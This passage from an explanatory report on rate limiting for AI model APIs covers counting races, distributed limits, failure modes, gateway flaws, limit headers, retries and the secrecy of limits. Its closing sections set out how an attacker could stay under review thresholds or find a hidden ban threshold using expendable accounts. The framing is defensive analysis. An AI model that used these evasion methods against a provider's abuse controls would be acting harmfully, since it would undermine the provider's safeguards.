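A single shared count can also go wrong when two requests arrive together. In an example from Guan, the counter is at 31, and the limiter reads that value for both requests before updating it. It then writes 32 twice, so the count is one too low. If the limit is 32, the limiter admits both requests even though only one place was left.

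The remedy is to make the check and the update a single step that nothing can interrupt, which programmers call an atomic operation:

```
unsafe:
    used = read the counter
    if used < limit:
        write used + 1 to the counter
        admit the request

safe, as one uninterrupted step:
    if counter < limit:
        counter = counter + 1
        admit the request
    else:
        refuse the request
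```

Making only the addition atomic isn't enough. If the limiter checks the counter for both requests before adding either one, the count correctly ends at 33, but the limiter has still admitted one request too many.

Guan's design uses Redis, an in-memory database. Redis can run a short script on its server and runs nothing else until the script finishes. The second request's script therefore starts with a count of 32 and refuses the request. Another method, compare-and-set, writes the new count only if the counter hasn't changed since the limiter read it. Otherwise, it tries again. This can also work, but a burst of requests from one customer may cause many retries.

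The damage from a race depends on the time between checking the count and updating it. If that gap is two milliseconds and requests arrive evenly at 100 per second, another request arrives during the gap only about one time in five. An attacker who sends 500 requests at the same instant could get many of them approved against the same outdated count.

The gap is widest when a limiter waits for a request to finish before counting it, as some AI gateways do with text tokens. GitHub (2021) did this because it doesn't count one type of response toward a client's limit, and acknowledged that a client could exceed its limit while the last permitted request was still in progress. It suggested counting every request at the start, then subtracting those that turn out to be exempt.

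Code outside the limiter can also cause a race. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-64865* (2026) describes a flaw in New API, a gateway for language models. An unrelated update to a user's stored record could overwrite deductions from their quota, leaving the balance too high. Version 1.0.0-rc.16 fixed the flaw.

### Central counts, local counts and leases

Suppose a customer has a limit of 1,000 requests per minute, and 20 gateways each receive 100 requests per second from that customer. The provider has three main ways to enforce the limit across all 20 gateways.

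**A central store** keeps the only count, and every gateway checks it before admitting a request. If updates are atomic, the gateways admit exactly 1,000 requests. But each request must wait for the store's reply, and the store must handle 2,000 checks per second for this customer alone.

*Uber's Rate Limiting System* (Jiang, Gutal and Sheth, 2026) explains why Uber rejected this design for traffic between its own services. Those services make hundreds of millions of calls per second, and an accurate central count would have needed hundreds of Redis clusters. When one large service replaced its Redis limiter with local decisions, requests taking more than six milliseconds fell from 100,000 to 20,000 per second.

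A few milliseconds of delay matter less to AI providers, because a model often takes seconds to answer. Distance is a bigger problem, since a gateway in Sydney may wait about 200 milliseconds to check a count stored in Virginia. The provider can reduce this delay by keeping each customer's count in the region that customer uses most.

**Local counts** let each gateway decide on its own and exchange totals with the others at intervals. If the gateways synchronise every two seconds, each admits 200 requests before the first exchange. That is far below 1,000, so no gateway refuses anything. Together they admit

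```
20 gateways × 100 requests per second × 2 seconds = 4,000 requests
```

against a limit of 1,000. Synchronising every tenth of a second cuts the number per interval to 200. The combined count then reaches 1,000 after half a second, and even if the gateways need one more interval to react, the total stays at 1,200.

The software company Databricks chose to count requests locally. According to ByteByteGo's *High Performance Rate Limiting at Databricks*, its clients report their counts about every 100 milliseconds instead of waiting for a remote decision. Guan says that Databricks accepted that traffic could temporarily exceed the limit in exchange for a tenfold improvement in its slowest response times.

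The counting algorithm determines whether the customer has to make up for an overshoot later. A fixed window discards its count of the 3,000 extra requests when the next minute begins, so the customer can send 4,000 every minute. A token bucket that allows a negative balance makes the customer wait roughly three minutes before sending more.

**Leases** are blocks of the request allowance that a central store assigns to gateways. A gateway uses up its block without contacting the store, then fetches another. The store never assigns more than 1,000 requests in total, so the gateways don't exceed the limit in normal operation. With blocks of ten, only one request in ten has to wait for the store.

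Leases can leave unused allowance at the wrong gateway. Once the store has lent everything, one gateway may have none left for its next request while the other 19 still hold up to 190 requests' worth between them. With blocks of 50, they could hold up to 950. A limit in text tokens needs large blocks, because a single answer may use thousands of tokens.

Crashes also make it hard to know when to reissue unused allowance. If a gateway stops responding with part of its block unused and the store reissues that part too early, the same allowance may be used twice, because the gateway may only have been disconnected. If the store waits too long, the customer loses that allowance. Databricks considered fetching allowance in advance but decided against it, partly because of such problems at startup, expiry and exhaustion.

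The table compares the designs for this customer, starting with a full allowance.

| Design | Delay for each request | Most admitted in the first minute | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full limit at every gateway, no exchange | none | 20,000 | none |
| Fixed share of 50 at every gateway | none | 1,000 | many when traffic is uneven |
| Central store | one round trip | 1,000 | none while the store works |
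| Local counts, exchanged every 2 seconds | none | 4,000 | few |
| Local counts, exchanged every 0.1 seconds | none | 1,200 | few |
| Leases of 10 | one round trip for every ten requests | 1,000 | up to 190 requests' worth out of reach |

For slow, long attacks, a one-time overshoot matters much less than counts that the provider never combines. At 60 requests per minute, an extra 3,000 requests adds less than 4% to what one account can send in a day, while ten separate counts let the attacker collect ten times as much over the whole attack.

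Cloudflare, which runs gateways for other companies' websites and APIs, has a product that counts requests separately at each location. According to Cloudflare's *Rate Limiting*, requests in Sydney count only towards the limit in Sydney. A caller with proxies near 20 Cloudflare locations could make up to 20 times as many requests as the configured limit allows, or slightly more, because the counts within each location are also approximate. Customers who need a strict worldwide limit can send all requests for one credential through a single object that checks and updates the count in one step.

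Some systems apply stricter checks only to callers who have reached the limit. Unkey's *Consistency model* describes a limiter that normally uses a count in local memory. After it refuses a caller, it checks the regional count before each decision about that caller for a set time. Most customers never experience the delay this check adds, and callers who keep exceeding the limit are measured more accurately. Regions still exchange counts too slowly to enforce a common limit over periods shorter than a minute.

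Uber went further and stopped counting individual requests at each server. Its servers report their traffic, and a central controller calculates what share to refuse:

```
share to refuse = (actual rate − limit) / actual rate
```

Uber's new method randomly refuses a third of the requests, across all servers, from a caller at 1.5 times its limit. Uber previously gave each server its own token bucket, but servers with bursts of traffic refused requests while the total was still below the limit. The new method lags behind real traffic by two to three seconds, so a very short, very large burst can get through. That is acceptable between a company's own services, but riskier on an AI service when an attacker needs only one success in a few thousand attempts.

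### When the shared count is wrong or unavailable

Providers often keep copies of a central store so that one broken machine doesn't stop the service, but the copies can differ. After GitHub moved its limiter to Redis, customers reported refusal messages that showed 5,000 requests left. The limiter had read a copy that still held the exhausted count from the previous period, so it prepared a refusal. It then updated the main store, where that period had ended, and put the fresh allowance in the message.

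GitHub fixed this by storing the end of each period with the count, so that its software could ignore old data, and by using the same reading for the refusal and the message. Its earlier system sometimes lost counts that were still active, because the limiter shared a cache with other applications and the cache deleted some of them when it filled up. The affected customers then got a new allowance too early.

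Guan's design can also lose counts. A Redis cluster confirms an update before copying it to the backup, so if the main server crashes in between, the backup takes over without that update. A network failure can also leave two servers both acting as the main one, and the cluster later discards some of their updates. Guan accepts these errors because losing a few counts is better than refusing all legitimate traffic.

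This is convincing for a short failure, because a customer at 4,000 requests per minute gains only 67 extra requests if the cluster loses one second of updates. A store that stays down is a harder problem because it leaves the gateways without any shared count.

A limiter that *fails open* admits every request when it stops working. Uber chose this design to avoid causing its own outages. Cloudflare also chose it. According to its *Troubleshoot rate limiting rules*, an overloaded data centre may skip counting and enforcement without alerting the customer. An attacker who can overload the limiter might therefore be able to disable it.

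Cloudflare applied the same principle after a major outage in November 2025, which began with a failed update to its bot detection. If the system can't read new data, it now uses the old configuration, and if that is missing too, it lets traffic through. This makes sense for a company whose failures can take thousands of websites offline. An AI provider has more to lose by failing open, because each admitted request can be expensive. If the same store also holds the spend caps, failing open removes those too, and a thief with a stolen key is limited only by the provider's capacity.

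A limiter that *fails closed* refuses every request when it can't reach the store. If 100 customers each send 60 requests per minute, a ten-minute failure causes 60,000 false refusals. An attacker who can overload the store could shut down the whole service.

A local emergency limit avoids both extremes. Each gateway always keeps its own rough count. If the store doesn't reply within, say, 50 milliseconds, the gateway enforces a lower limit from that count until the store recovers. For the customer with a limit of 1,000 requests per minute and 20 gateways, the provider might choose one of these:

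| Emergency limit at each gateway | Most admitted per minute by all 20 | Available through a single gateway |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000 | 50 |
| 200 | 4,000 | 200 |
| 1,000 | 20,000 | 1,000 |

A limit of 50 per gateway keeps the total within the normal limit, but a customer who uses only one gateway loses 95% of the usual allowance. With a limit of 200 per gateway, that customer loses 80%, and an attacker who reaches every gateway gets four times the normal limit.

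Raghavan and colleagues proposed that each limiter track how many others it can reach and lower the shared limit by 1/*N* for each one it has lost. If a network failure splits 20 gateways into two groups of ten, each group enforces 500 requests per minute and the total stays at 1,000. A gateway that loses contact with all the others enforces 50. They didn't analyse how the rule would perform under deliberate attack.

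An AI provider could also set emergency limits by account. An established customer might keep its normal rate through each gateway, while a new account gets a very low limit. For spend caps, each gateway could store the last confirmed balance and block accounts that were already close to the cap. Once the store is back, the gateways also need to report the requests they admitted during the failure, or that usage will never count toward any customer's limits.

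### Several ways to use one account

Even a perfect count covers only the requests that the provider includes in it. Anthropic gives most of its models separate allowances but combines some older versions. These are the standard limits on its entry tier:

| Model or group | Requests per minute | Output text tokens per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | 4,000 | 100,000 |
| Fable 5.1 and 5, combined | 4,000 | 100,000 |
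| Opus 5.5 | 4,000 | 400,000 |
| Opus 5 | 1,000 | 400,000 |
| Opus 4.5, 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8, combined | 1,000 | 400,000 |
| Sonnet 5.5, 5 and 4.6, separate limits added up | 6,000 | 1,200,000 |
| Haiku 5.5 and 4.5, separate limits added up | 5,000 | 800,000 |
| **Total** | **25,000** | **3,400,000** |

An attacker who will take answers from any Opus model can get 1.2 million output text tokens per minute, three times the limit for Opus 5.5 alone. Switching between Opus 4.7 and 4.8 doesn't add to this total, because they share an allowance. The combined limit is less useful to an attacker who wants to copy one particular model. Extra models do help an attacker who repeatedly tries to get prohibited output and doesn't care which one produces it, and an older version may have weaker safeguards.

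Honest customers can also use the total if their work doesn't depend on a specific model. The bookshop's program could switch to Sonnet 5.5 when it runs out of allowance for Opus 5.5. But a customer who has tested and approved only one model has to plan around that model's limit.

Batch jobs have separate limits, so the limits on direct requests do little to slow someone who is willing to wait for a batch. On the entry tier, a customer can make 1,000 API calls per minute to the batch service, and a single call can submit a batch of 100,000 requests. A distillation set of 10,000 prompts fits into one call. Batch jobs are also exempt from ramp limits.

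Anthropic's hosted agent service limits operations such as creating an agent or a session to 300 per minute. If the bookshop started a new session for each email, it could handle at most 300 emails per minute, even though Opus 5.5 allows 4,000 direct requests. Fast mode, which returns answers sooner, and the file storage service also have their own limits. A program that uses several of these services can run only as fast as the most restrictive one allows.

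Cloud resellers may apply limits to a different unit than the model provider does. Anthropic says it sets limits for each organisation, while AWS's *Rate limits and quotas*, which covers access to Claude through Amazon's cloud, says that entry-level limits apply to each workspace within an organisation. If both descriptions are accurate, a customer on AWS might get more capacity by creating more workspaces. AWS refers readers to Anthropic's page for current values, but says that customers who come through AWS don't move to higher tiers automatically, so two equally active customers can end up with different limits.

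Chat subscriptions use units that customers can't easily compare with any of these. Anthropic's Max plans offer 5 or 20 times as much usage per session as the $20 Pro plan, according to MacRumors' *Claude Code Users Report Rapid Rate Limit Drain, Suspect Bug* (2026). Sessions last five hours, and a weekly limit also applies. A subscriber can't add this allowance to an API limit in text tokens per minute to work out their total Claude allowance.

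Separate limits are sensible for managing capacity, since a rush on one model needn't block customers of another, but they are a poor way to limit how much one party can extract. To do that, a provider also needs a count of each account's use across all models and services, weighted by cost. Anthropic's monthly spend cap does this in dollars for API use, but an organisation on the Scale tier can spend $200,000 before it takes effect. Resellers and shared subscriptions make a combined count even harder.

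### Wrong limits and missing enforcement

On 19 June 2026, about 3% of subscribers to the Pro and Max plans for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, saw an incorrect weekly usage limit, and some couldn't send messages at all. Anthropic fixed the error the same day and reset the five-hour and weekly limits of everyone affected, according to its statement in ASCII.jp (2026).

A month later, Claude Code asked some Max subscribers to spend usage credits on Fable 5, although their plan included the model. The problem lasted about eight hours, according to IsDown's *Fable 5 requiring usage credits on Max plans* (2026), which reproduces Anthropic's status report. The usage count may have been correct, but the software applied the wrong rule for what a subscription covers.

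A counting error can be hard to distinguish from heavy use. In March 2026, Max subscribers told MacRumors and online forums that their five-hour allowances ran out in one or two hours, though they were doing the same work as before. One user reported that usage jumped from 21% to 100% after a single prompt. Some suspected a bug and others thought Anthropic had changed how it measured usage, but users can't tell these explanations apart from outside.

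Errors that admit too many requests are harder to notice, because customers seldom complain about them. In November 2025, after moving customers to a new rate-limiting system, Cloudflare had errors of this kind and the opposite kind within two days. Some limits took effect well before they should have, according to IsDown's *Cloudflare WAF* (2025). The next day, Cloudflare reported that the move had duplicated some rules and that some limits were not taking effect at all. That second problem lasted about six hours, according to IsDown. IsDown's *Rulesets Rate Limiting accuracy* (2026) records that in April 2026 Cloudflare investigated another fault, which may have prevented it from correctly enforcing limits on some requests.

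A limit can also fail because of a conflict between settings, even when the service has no fault. Cloudflare's troubleshooting guide describes a rule that applies to a particular website name. The gateway checks the name when a request arrives, and in some configurations checks it again before adding to the count. If another setting changes the name between the two checks, the rule matches every request but never counts any, and an administrator who looks only at the rule won't find the problem.

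Security flaws in gateway software can give users control over their own limits. NVD's *CVE-2026-71479 Detail* describes a second flaw in New API, an arithmetic error that could turn a charge into account credit. A user could then drain the money that the gateway's operator had deposited with AI providers. Version 1.0.0-rc.18 fixed the error. Snyk's *Missing Authentication for Critical Function* (2026) reports that an ordinary user of LiteLLM, another widely used gateway, could change a spending limit that only administrators or owners should control. Version 1.82.4 fixed that flaw.

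Neither flaw depended on sending requests quickly, so a better counting algorithm wouldn't have helped. Operators can catch many such errors by comparing the limiter's count with a separate record, such as the AI provider's bills. If the limiter shows 3,000 requests for an hour and the bill shows 12,000, some requests weren't counted. Operators can also regularly run a test account over its limit from several locations, which can reveal a rule that no longer works before an attacker finds it.

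## What the caller is told about a limit

Callers can learn about a limit from the documentation, the account dashboard, the headers on successful responses, and the error returned when a request is refused. When an allowance runs out early, a customer can tell a counting error from heavy use only if the provider shows what it has counted.

### Where a caller can find a limit

Documentation lets developers plan for rate limits before sending any requests. Anthropic publishes its standard limits for each model and tier, while OpenAI explains the units it uses and refers customers to their account settings for the amounts. Published tables can't cover every customer, and Anthropic's don't include the limits for its Evaluation tier. Tables are also a poor source of limits for a program, because a number copied into the code becomes wrong when the account changes tier.

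The dashboard shows the limits of the customer's own account. Anthropic's charts show each hour's busiest minute next to the limit, so the bookshop can see how much more it can use. The charts can't show a burst within a few seconds, though such a burst may be enough to cause a refusal. A program can also read the account's limits, and change those of its workspaces, through Anthropic's Rate Limits API. OpenAI can alert customers whose usage stays close to a limit.

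Headers are short labelled lines sent with an HTTP response. If they include the remaining allowance, a program can slow down before it reaches the limit. For example, with 12 requests left for the next 20 seconds, it could send one every 1.7 seconds.

A refusal comes too late to prevent the failure, but it can include the limit the caller reached and how long to wait. It is also the only one of the four that a program can't ignore.

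### The IETF draft on rate-limit headers

Web services have used many different headers for this purpose, and the same name can have different meanings. `X-RateLimit-Remaining`, for example, may hold a number of seconds, a number of milliseconds or a date. Polli, Martinez and Miller (2026), in *RateLimit header fields for HTTP*, propose a common format through the IETF. One header describes the rule and the other describes the caller's current position. For the bookshop, they might look like this:

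```
RateLimit-Policy: "per-minute";q=60;qu="requests";w=60;pk=:Ym9va3Nob3A=:
RateLimit: "per-minute";r=12;t=20;pk=:Ym9va3Nob3A=:
```

In the first line:

- `"per-minute"` is the provider's name for the rule.
- `q=60` is the quota, the amount the rule allows.
- `qu="requests"` is the unit. A provider may leave it out, in which case the unit is requests.
- `w=60` is the length of the period in seconds.
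- `pk` is the "partition key", which identifies the limit key whose allowance the request used.

In the second line, `r=12` and `t=20` mean that the bookshop has no more than 12 requests remaining for the next 20 seconds. The full allowance may not be restored after that. The first line should stay the same between responses, but the second may change every time.

A service with several rules can report only the one closest to running out. In one of the draft's examples, a client may use 1,000 units an hour and 5,000 a day, and has used 4,900 after 14 hours. The service reports the daily rule, which leaves the client 100 units for the remaining ten hours.

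A positive remaining allowance doesn't guarantee that the next request will succeed. A server may lower the allowance at any time, for instance when its machines are overloaded, so a client with 60 units left may have only 20 after one more request. A server with spare capacity may also answer a client whose allowance is zero. Headers that report the allowance are also wrong if the underlying count is wrong, as when GitHub refused customers while reporting that they had 5,000 requests left.

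Badly chosen values can cause a burst. Suppose the rule allows 10,000 units per 1,000 seconds, but the second header reports `r=10000;t=10`. A client that divides the first number by the second will send 1,000 units per second, when the rule allows an average of ten. Polli and colleagues tell servers to report a smaller allowance or a longer time in such cases, and recommend adding a short-term limit to any long-term one.

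The draft's three units are requests, bytes of content and concurrent requests. None covers text tokens, the unit that matters most on an AI service. A provider could add its own parameter for tokens, but general-purpose software wouldn't recognize it. If the provider also left out the unit parameter, `qu`, such software would treat a limit of 400,000 text tokens as 400,000 requests. The gap could be closed without changing the format by adding a new unit, which requires a written specification and an expert's review.

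The draft also defines three kinds of refusal that a program can recognise, each of which lists the rules involved.

| Refusal | Suggested status | Meaning | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quota exceeded | 429 | The caller used more than a rule allows | Wait until that rule permits more |
| Temporary reduced capacity | 503 | The service can currently handle less than usual | Slow down and try again later |
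| Abnormal usage detected | 429 | The pattern of requests looks accidental or malicious | Stop and have a person investigate |

The third kind is useful to an honest developer whose program is stuck in a loop, since waiting won't fix the loop. But an attacker can also learn from it that the provider has noticed something, which is one argument for withholding information about limits.

The draft isn't a standard yet. Version 11 appeared on 23 May 2026 and lapsed on 24 November, with no version 12 by early December. A new version could still follow. The draft's history in the IETF's *RateLimit header fields for HTTP* (2025) shows that two earlier versions also lapsed before new ones appeared, one after nine months and the other after nine days. In January 2026 Pardue, in *draft-ietf-httpapi-ratelimit-headers-10 early Httpdir review*, considered the technical design of version 10 sound but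 rated the document "Not Ready", mainly because it lacked precision. His largest concern was the loose rule for extra parameters, which is still in version 11. The main unit in version 11 is also "requests" in the text but "request" in the proposed official list.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI return

Anthropic and OpenAI each use their own headers. Anthropic reports the limit, the remaining allowance and the reset time for requests, input text tokens and output text tokens. It rounds remaining tokens to the nearest thousand, so a value of 1,000 can mean anything from 500 to about 1,500. That is precise enough to pace a program allowed 400,000 tokens a minute. OpenAI reports requests and text tokens, and its sample value of 149,984 remaining tokens is unrounded.

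Another set of Anthropic headers shows the most restrictive text-token limit in effect. If the bookshop has used up one workspace's allowance, these headers give the workspace's limit, even if the organisation has plenty left. The customer can see which limit is blocking it now, but may raise that limit and then reach the next one.

OpenAI gives the reset time as a duration, such as six minutes, while Anthropic gives a date and time. A date and time works only if the caller's clock is right. If the bookshop's clock is 30 seconds slow, its program will wait 30 seconds too long. For this reason, the IETF draft gives the number of seconds until the reset.

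None of the headers Anthropic lists shows the ramp limit or how much of the monthly spend cap is left. A customer can therefore see a large remaining allowance and still have the next request refused. The refusal usually gives the current ramp limit and its step, but a customer needs those numbers earlier to avoid being refused.

The next table compares the refusals. The OpenAI codes for spending come from OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API rate limits and 429 errors*.

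| Situation | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Too many requests or text tokens | 429, `rate_limit_error` | 429, with a message about requests or text tokens |
| Traffic grew too quickly | 429, `ramp_limit_exceeded` | 429, `slow_down` |
| Provider is overloaded | 529, `overloaded_error` | 503, `server_is_overloaded` |
| Customer reached the provider's monthly cap | 429, `enforced_spend_limit_reached`, no retry time | 429, `organization_usage_limit_exceeded` |
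| Customer reached its own spending limit | 400, `invalid_request_error` | 429, `organization_spend_limit_exceeded`, or a similar code for a project or key |

Both companies used to tell callers less about errors caused by rapid growth in their usage. In mid-2025 Anthropic warned that sudden increases in usage could lead to more 529 errors, the code for an overloaded API. A customer who received one couldn't tell whether to slow down or wait for the API to recover. By October 2025, Anthropic's *HTTP errors* attributed some 429 errors to "acceleration limits", and such refusals now have their own code. Some of OpenAI's services likewise used to return status 503 with the code `slow_down` both when a customer's usage grew too quickly and when the service was overloaded.

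### When a program treats every 429 alike

Suppose the bookshop's program waits one minute after every 429 and tries again until it succeeds. This works for a per-minute limit. But if the bookshop reaches its monthly spend cap with 20 days left, the program will retry each email up to 28,800 times before the cap resets. Meanwhile customers get no replies, and someone reading the program's log could think the delay is brief. OpenAI also returns a 429 when a prepaid balance is empty, and waiting does not refill the balance.

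After hitting a growth limit, the program may exceed it again if it holds back all its waiting emails for a minute and then sends them at once. It needs to restart at a lower rate and speed up gradually.

A program that gives up after every 429 makes the opposite mistake and abandons emails that it could have answered seconds later. Checking the broad error type doesn't help, because Anthropic uses `rate_limit_error` for rate limits, ramp limits and its own spend cap. The absence of a retry time isn't a reliable sign of a spend cap either, since other refusals may also lack one. The program has to read the specific code:

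```
if the code reports a spending limit or an empty balance:
    stop and alert the account owner
else if the code reports growth that was too fast:
    wait, restart at a lower rate, then increase it gradually
else if the code reports a rate limit or an overloaded model:
    wait at least as long as the provider asks, plus a random delay
    try again, up to a fixed number of attempts
else:
    stop and record the error
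```

Even this program can miss a spending problem if it checks only 429 errors. When an Anthropic customer reaches a spending limit it set for itself, the API usually returns status 400, which normally means a badly formed request. A developer who sees only the status could waste hours looking for a mistake in the request.

### Retries and synchronised returns

The standard way to retry is exponential backoff, in which a program waits, say, one second after the first failure, then two, four and eight, up to some maximum. This keeps delays small when a problem is short and avoids a constant stream of retries when it is long. If the refusal has a `Retry-After` header, which gives the number of seconds to wait, the program should wait at least that long. This is especially important at OpenAI, which counts failed requests toward the limit.

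Backoff also needs a random delay, or callers that fail together will return together. Suppose a service that can admit 100 requests per second refuses 1,000 programs in the same second. If they all wait exactly ten seconds, the service admits 100 and refuses 900. If the rest double their wait after each refusal, the service admits the last 100 after almost three hours, although it has been idle for most of that time. If each program instead picks a random moment in the next 20 seconds, about 50 arrive per second, and almost all succeed on their first retry.

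A shared reset time has the same effect. Polli and colleagues warn that if a daily allowance resets at 18:00, all the waiting clients are likely to send requests then, and suggest that servers vary the time they report. Token buckets avoid most of this problem because they refill continuously. Anthropic's monthly spend caps, however, all reset at midnight UTC on the first of the month, though its ramp limits should reduce any surge in requests.

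Retries can also multiply when several layers of software make them. Anthropic says its official libraries for calling Claude retry twice by default, so each call can produce three requests. If the bookshop's code makes up to five attempts, one email can cause 15 requests. OpenAI recommends switching off retries in one layer or counting both layers toward a single maximum. If the provider asks for a longer wait than the program supports, the program should postpone the request instead of retrying early.

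### Programs that adjust their own rate

Backoff works poorly when many programs share one limit and can't see each other's traffic. In *Rethinking HTTP API Rate Limiting*, Farkiani, Liu and Crowley (2026) tested alternatives in which each program learns from the refusals it receives. They assumed the service returns 429 with no retry time or other information.

In their first method, the Adaptive Token Bucket, each program limits its requests with its own token bucket. A success raises the bucket's refill rate, usually by 20%. A refusal empties the bucket and roughly halves the rate. Internet connections have long adjusted their speed in a similar way when the network drops data.

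The second method, the Assisted Adaptive Token Bucket, adds a separate server. Each program reports to it how many requests it has sent and whether any were refused, and receives the group's totals. After a refusal, the program cuts its rate to a half or a third, and programs that carry more of the load make the larger cut. It then waits long enough for the group's backlog to clear. The method doesn't require any cooperation from the service that enforces the limit.

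The team placed a real rate limiter in front of a service that multiplied two numbers. The limiter's bucket held 100 credits and gained 80 per minute, so it could admit 500 requests in five minutes. The programs sent 400 to 800 requests, based either on the log of a real search page or on artificial traffic from five or 100 clients. The table compares the results for 800 requests with those of ordinary exponential backoff.

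| Traffic | Adaptive: fewer 429 errors | Adaptive: longer total time | Assisted: fewer 429 errors | Assisted: longer total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search log, 27 users | 70.1% | 21.3% | 93.2% | 27.6% |
| Five clients | 70.3% | 13.2% | 97.3% | 19.8% |
| 100 clients | 90.5% | 23.1% | 91.7% | 11.7% |

The assisted method isn't always better. With 100 clients and 500 requests, it cut errors by 77.8%, compared with 91.5% for the simpler method. In the test with 100 clients and 800 requests, it sent an average of 1,106 reports, more than one per request. Those reports don't count toward the limit, but someone has to run the server that receives them.

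These gains probably depend on the programs having so little information. Accurate retry times in response headers might make ordinary backoff much more efficient, but Farkiani and colleagues leave the use of such headers to future work. Unlike requests to a language model, their requests all used the same amount of resources and finished almost instantly. Most importantly, the methods rely on callers to cooperate. An attacker has no reason to slow down after a refusal, so the provider still has to enforce the limit.

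### AI agents and refusals

An AI agent's calls to a model depend on one another, so one permanent failure can end the whole task. If each call has a 1% chance of failing permanently, a task of 50 calls fails about 39% of the time. Running several agents on one account also creates the shared-limit problem within a single company.

In *HiveMind*, Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues (2026) ran 11 programming agents on one Anthropic API key in April 2026. Three failed partway through, after each had used about 45,000 tokens. Two lost their connections and one received a server error, so none failed because of a 429 (rate-limit) error. The researchers believe that starting the agents five seconds apart would have prevented the failures, but they did not report testing this on the same task.

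They then built a program that all the agents use to reach the provider. It reads the provider's headers, pauses the agents when few requests remain, and makes all retries itself. In tests on a simulated AI service, five agents managed without it. With ten or more, 73% to 100% of agents failed without the program, compared with 0% to 18% with it.

The comparison probably makes coordination look better than it is, because the simulated agents gave up at the first error they couldn't recover from, while many real ones retry. In a test with 11 agents, removing the shared retries caused seven failures, and removing the part that tracks rate limits caused none. Reading headers therefore added no measurable benefit once good retries were in place. The test was small, though, and the complete system lost two of 11 agents in one run of this scenario and none in another, so a difference of one or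 two agents means little.

The wording of a refusal also matters if the agent's software passes it to the model instead of handling it. Xu and Wu (2026), in *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, tested this with tools connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to link models to other software. They gave five OpenAI models 24 tasks in which one call hit a rate limit, and ran each task three times with each error message.

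| Message after the refusal | Tasks recovered |
|---|---|
| A general notice that the operation failed | 59% |
| The cause alone | 5% |
| The cause and "Wait before retrying." | 6% |
| The cause and an instruction to wait a few seconds and repeat the named call | 88% |

The agents were much less likely to recover when the error stated the cause than when it was vague. They had no clock and no way to wait, so most ended the task when they learned that a rate limit was responsible. That is a reasonable response to a 429, but it didn't help the user. In 150 widely used MCP servers, the study also found 30 rate-limit messages that suggested a next step. Twenty said to wait and retry, and none named the call to repeat.

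In the experiment, immediate retries always succeeded. Under a real limit, an agent that can't wait might call again at once and get another refusal. It is safer for the software around the model to do the waiting and pass on only the final result. Otherwise, an agent that retries inside a program that also retries could multiply requests, as two layers of ordinary software can.

### What headers can leak

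Telling callers their remaining allowance can reveal how busy the provider is. If the provider lowers everyone's allowance when its machines are nearly full, an attacker can watch the number fall and flood the service at that moment. Polli and colleagues advise servers not to give untrusted callers capacity information that would help them overload the system. A fixed limit for each customer reveals much less because it doesn't change with load.

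The number can also reveal the activity of other people who share the limit key. Suppose someone at the bookshop sends a request and sees 59 remaining, then sends another ten seconds later and sees 41. If the allowance didn't refill in between, the bookshop's other users sent 17 requests. Anthropic's rounding hides small amounts of text-token use, but its documentation doesn't mention rounding for requests.

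Outsiders may also be able to read an account's remaining allowance if failed logins count against it. An attacker could send requests in the victim's name with a wrong password and read the allowance from the headers of each refusal. They could also use up the allowance this way. A provider can prevent both by confirming the caller's identity before it reads or changes the account's count, and by counting failed logins separately.

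Partition keys carry a similar risk. The key in the bookshop's headers is the word "bookshop" in a common encoding that anyone can reverse. The draft tells servers to keep sensitive information out of these keys and warns that identifying information in them could help someone impersonate a customer.

A provider can use retry times to identify callers who are trying to stay anonymous. For example, it could tell one caller to wait 3,417 seconds and then recognise whoever returns at that moment. Polli and colleagues consider this a minor concern for most services, which already know who their callers are. It matters more for services that use anonymous credentials.

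Callers should also be cautious about the headers they receive. A faulty or malicious server between the caller and the provider could report an enormous allowance, causing the caller to flood the service. It could also report a wait of 1,000,000 seconds, which would keep a program that follows the instruction offline for more than 11 days. The draft recommends that programs set their own maximum for request rates and decide in advance how to handle unusually long waits.

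## Whether limits should be secret

Headers can reveal how busy a provider is or what other people on the same account are doing, so some secrecy about limits is sensible. Deciding how much is harder, partly because a provider can withhold several different things.

| What the provider withholds | What the caller notices |
|---|---|
| The amount of a quota | Refusals begin at a point nobody could have predicted |
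| A change to a quota | Refusals begin earlier or later than last week |
| The signals that mark an account as suspicious | Nothing, until the provider acts on them |
| The fact that it has restricted an account | Slower service or more refusals, with no explanation |
| The quality of its answers | Answers that look normal but are worse |

An argument for hiding the rules that trigger a review often doesn't apply to rate limits. If attackers learn that opening many new accounts with one payment card triggers a review, they can avoid it by using more cards. Knowing that the limit is 60 requests per minute doesn't let them make more than that from each account.

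### The argument for secrecy

The case for secrecy rests on four premises:

1. Attackers who know a threshold will stay just below it.
2. Attackers who don't know it will take less, for fear of crossing it.
3. Finding it takes them long enough to matter.
4. The secrecy costs attackers more than it costs honest customers.

The first premise is true but harmless for an ordinary quota, since a caller who sends 59 requests per minute under a limit of 60 is complying with it. The premise matters for suspicion signals. If a provider reviews every account that sends over 1,000 requests a day, an attacker who knows this will send 990 and avoid the review. Even then, the attacker may not need to know the threshold. The accounts in Anthropic's February report averaged about 670 exchanges over a whole campaign, which is low enough to stay under most thresholds.

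Suppose the second premise also holds. An attacker with 20 accounts faces a hidden threshold of 1,000 requests a day per account, stays at 200 on each to avoid reaching it, and finds the real number after two weeks. Secrecy has then denied the attacker 16,000 answers a day for 14 days, or 224,000 in total, which is 12% of the 1.8 million available over a 90-day campaign. A published limit of 200 would have held the attacker to 4,000 a day for the whole campaign, although it would also have restricted more of the honest customers.

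The other two premises depend on how difficult it is to find a hidden threshold.

### How long a threshold stays hidden

An ordinary quota is almost impossible to hide, because a caller can find it in one attempt by sending requests until one fails and counting those that succeeded. Honest customers discover it by accident.

A threshold that leads to a ban is harder to find if the provider bans accounts only at the end of the day. Suppose there are 10,000 possible values. The attacker can test the middle one by sending that many requests, see whether the account is banned, and rule out half the values. Since 2^14 is 16,384, this binary search needs at most 14 trials if the threshold is fixed and each trial gives a clear answer.

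The search assumes that the attacker can lose accounts and still continue. Someone with a single account has to start at the bottom and add one request a day. With two accounts, the first can climb in large steps until the provider closes it, and the second can then search within the last step, adding one request at a time. The table gives the worst case for the best possible strategy.

| Accounts the searcher can lose | Trials needed | Time at one trial a day |
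|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,999 | 27 years |
| 2 | 141 | under 5 months |
| 3 | 40 | 40 days |
| 5 | 18 | 18 days |
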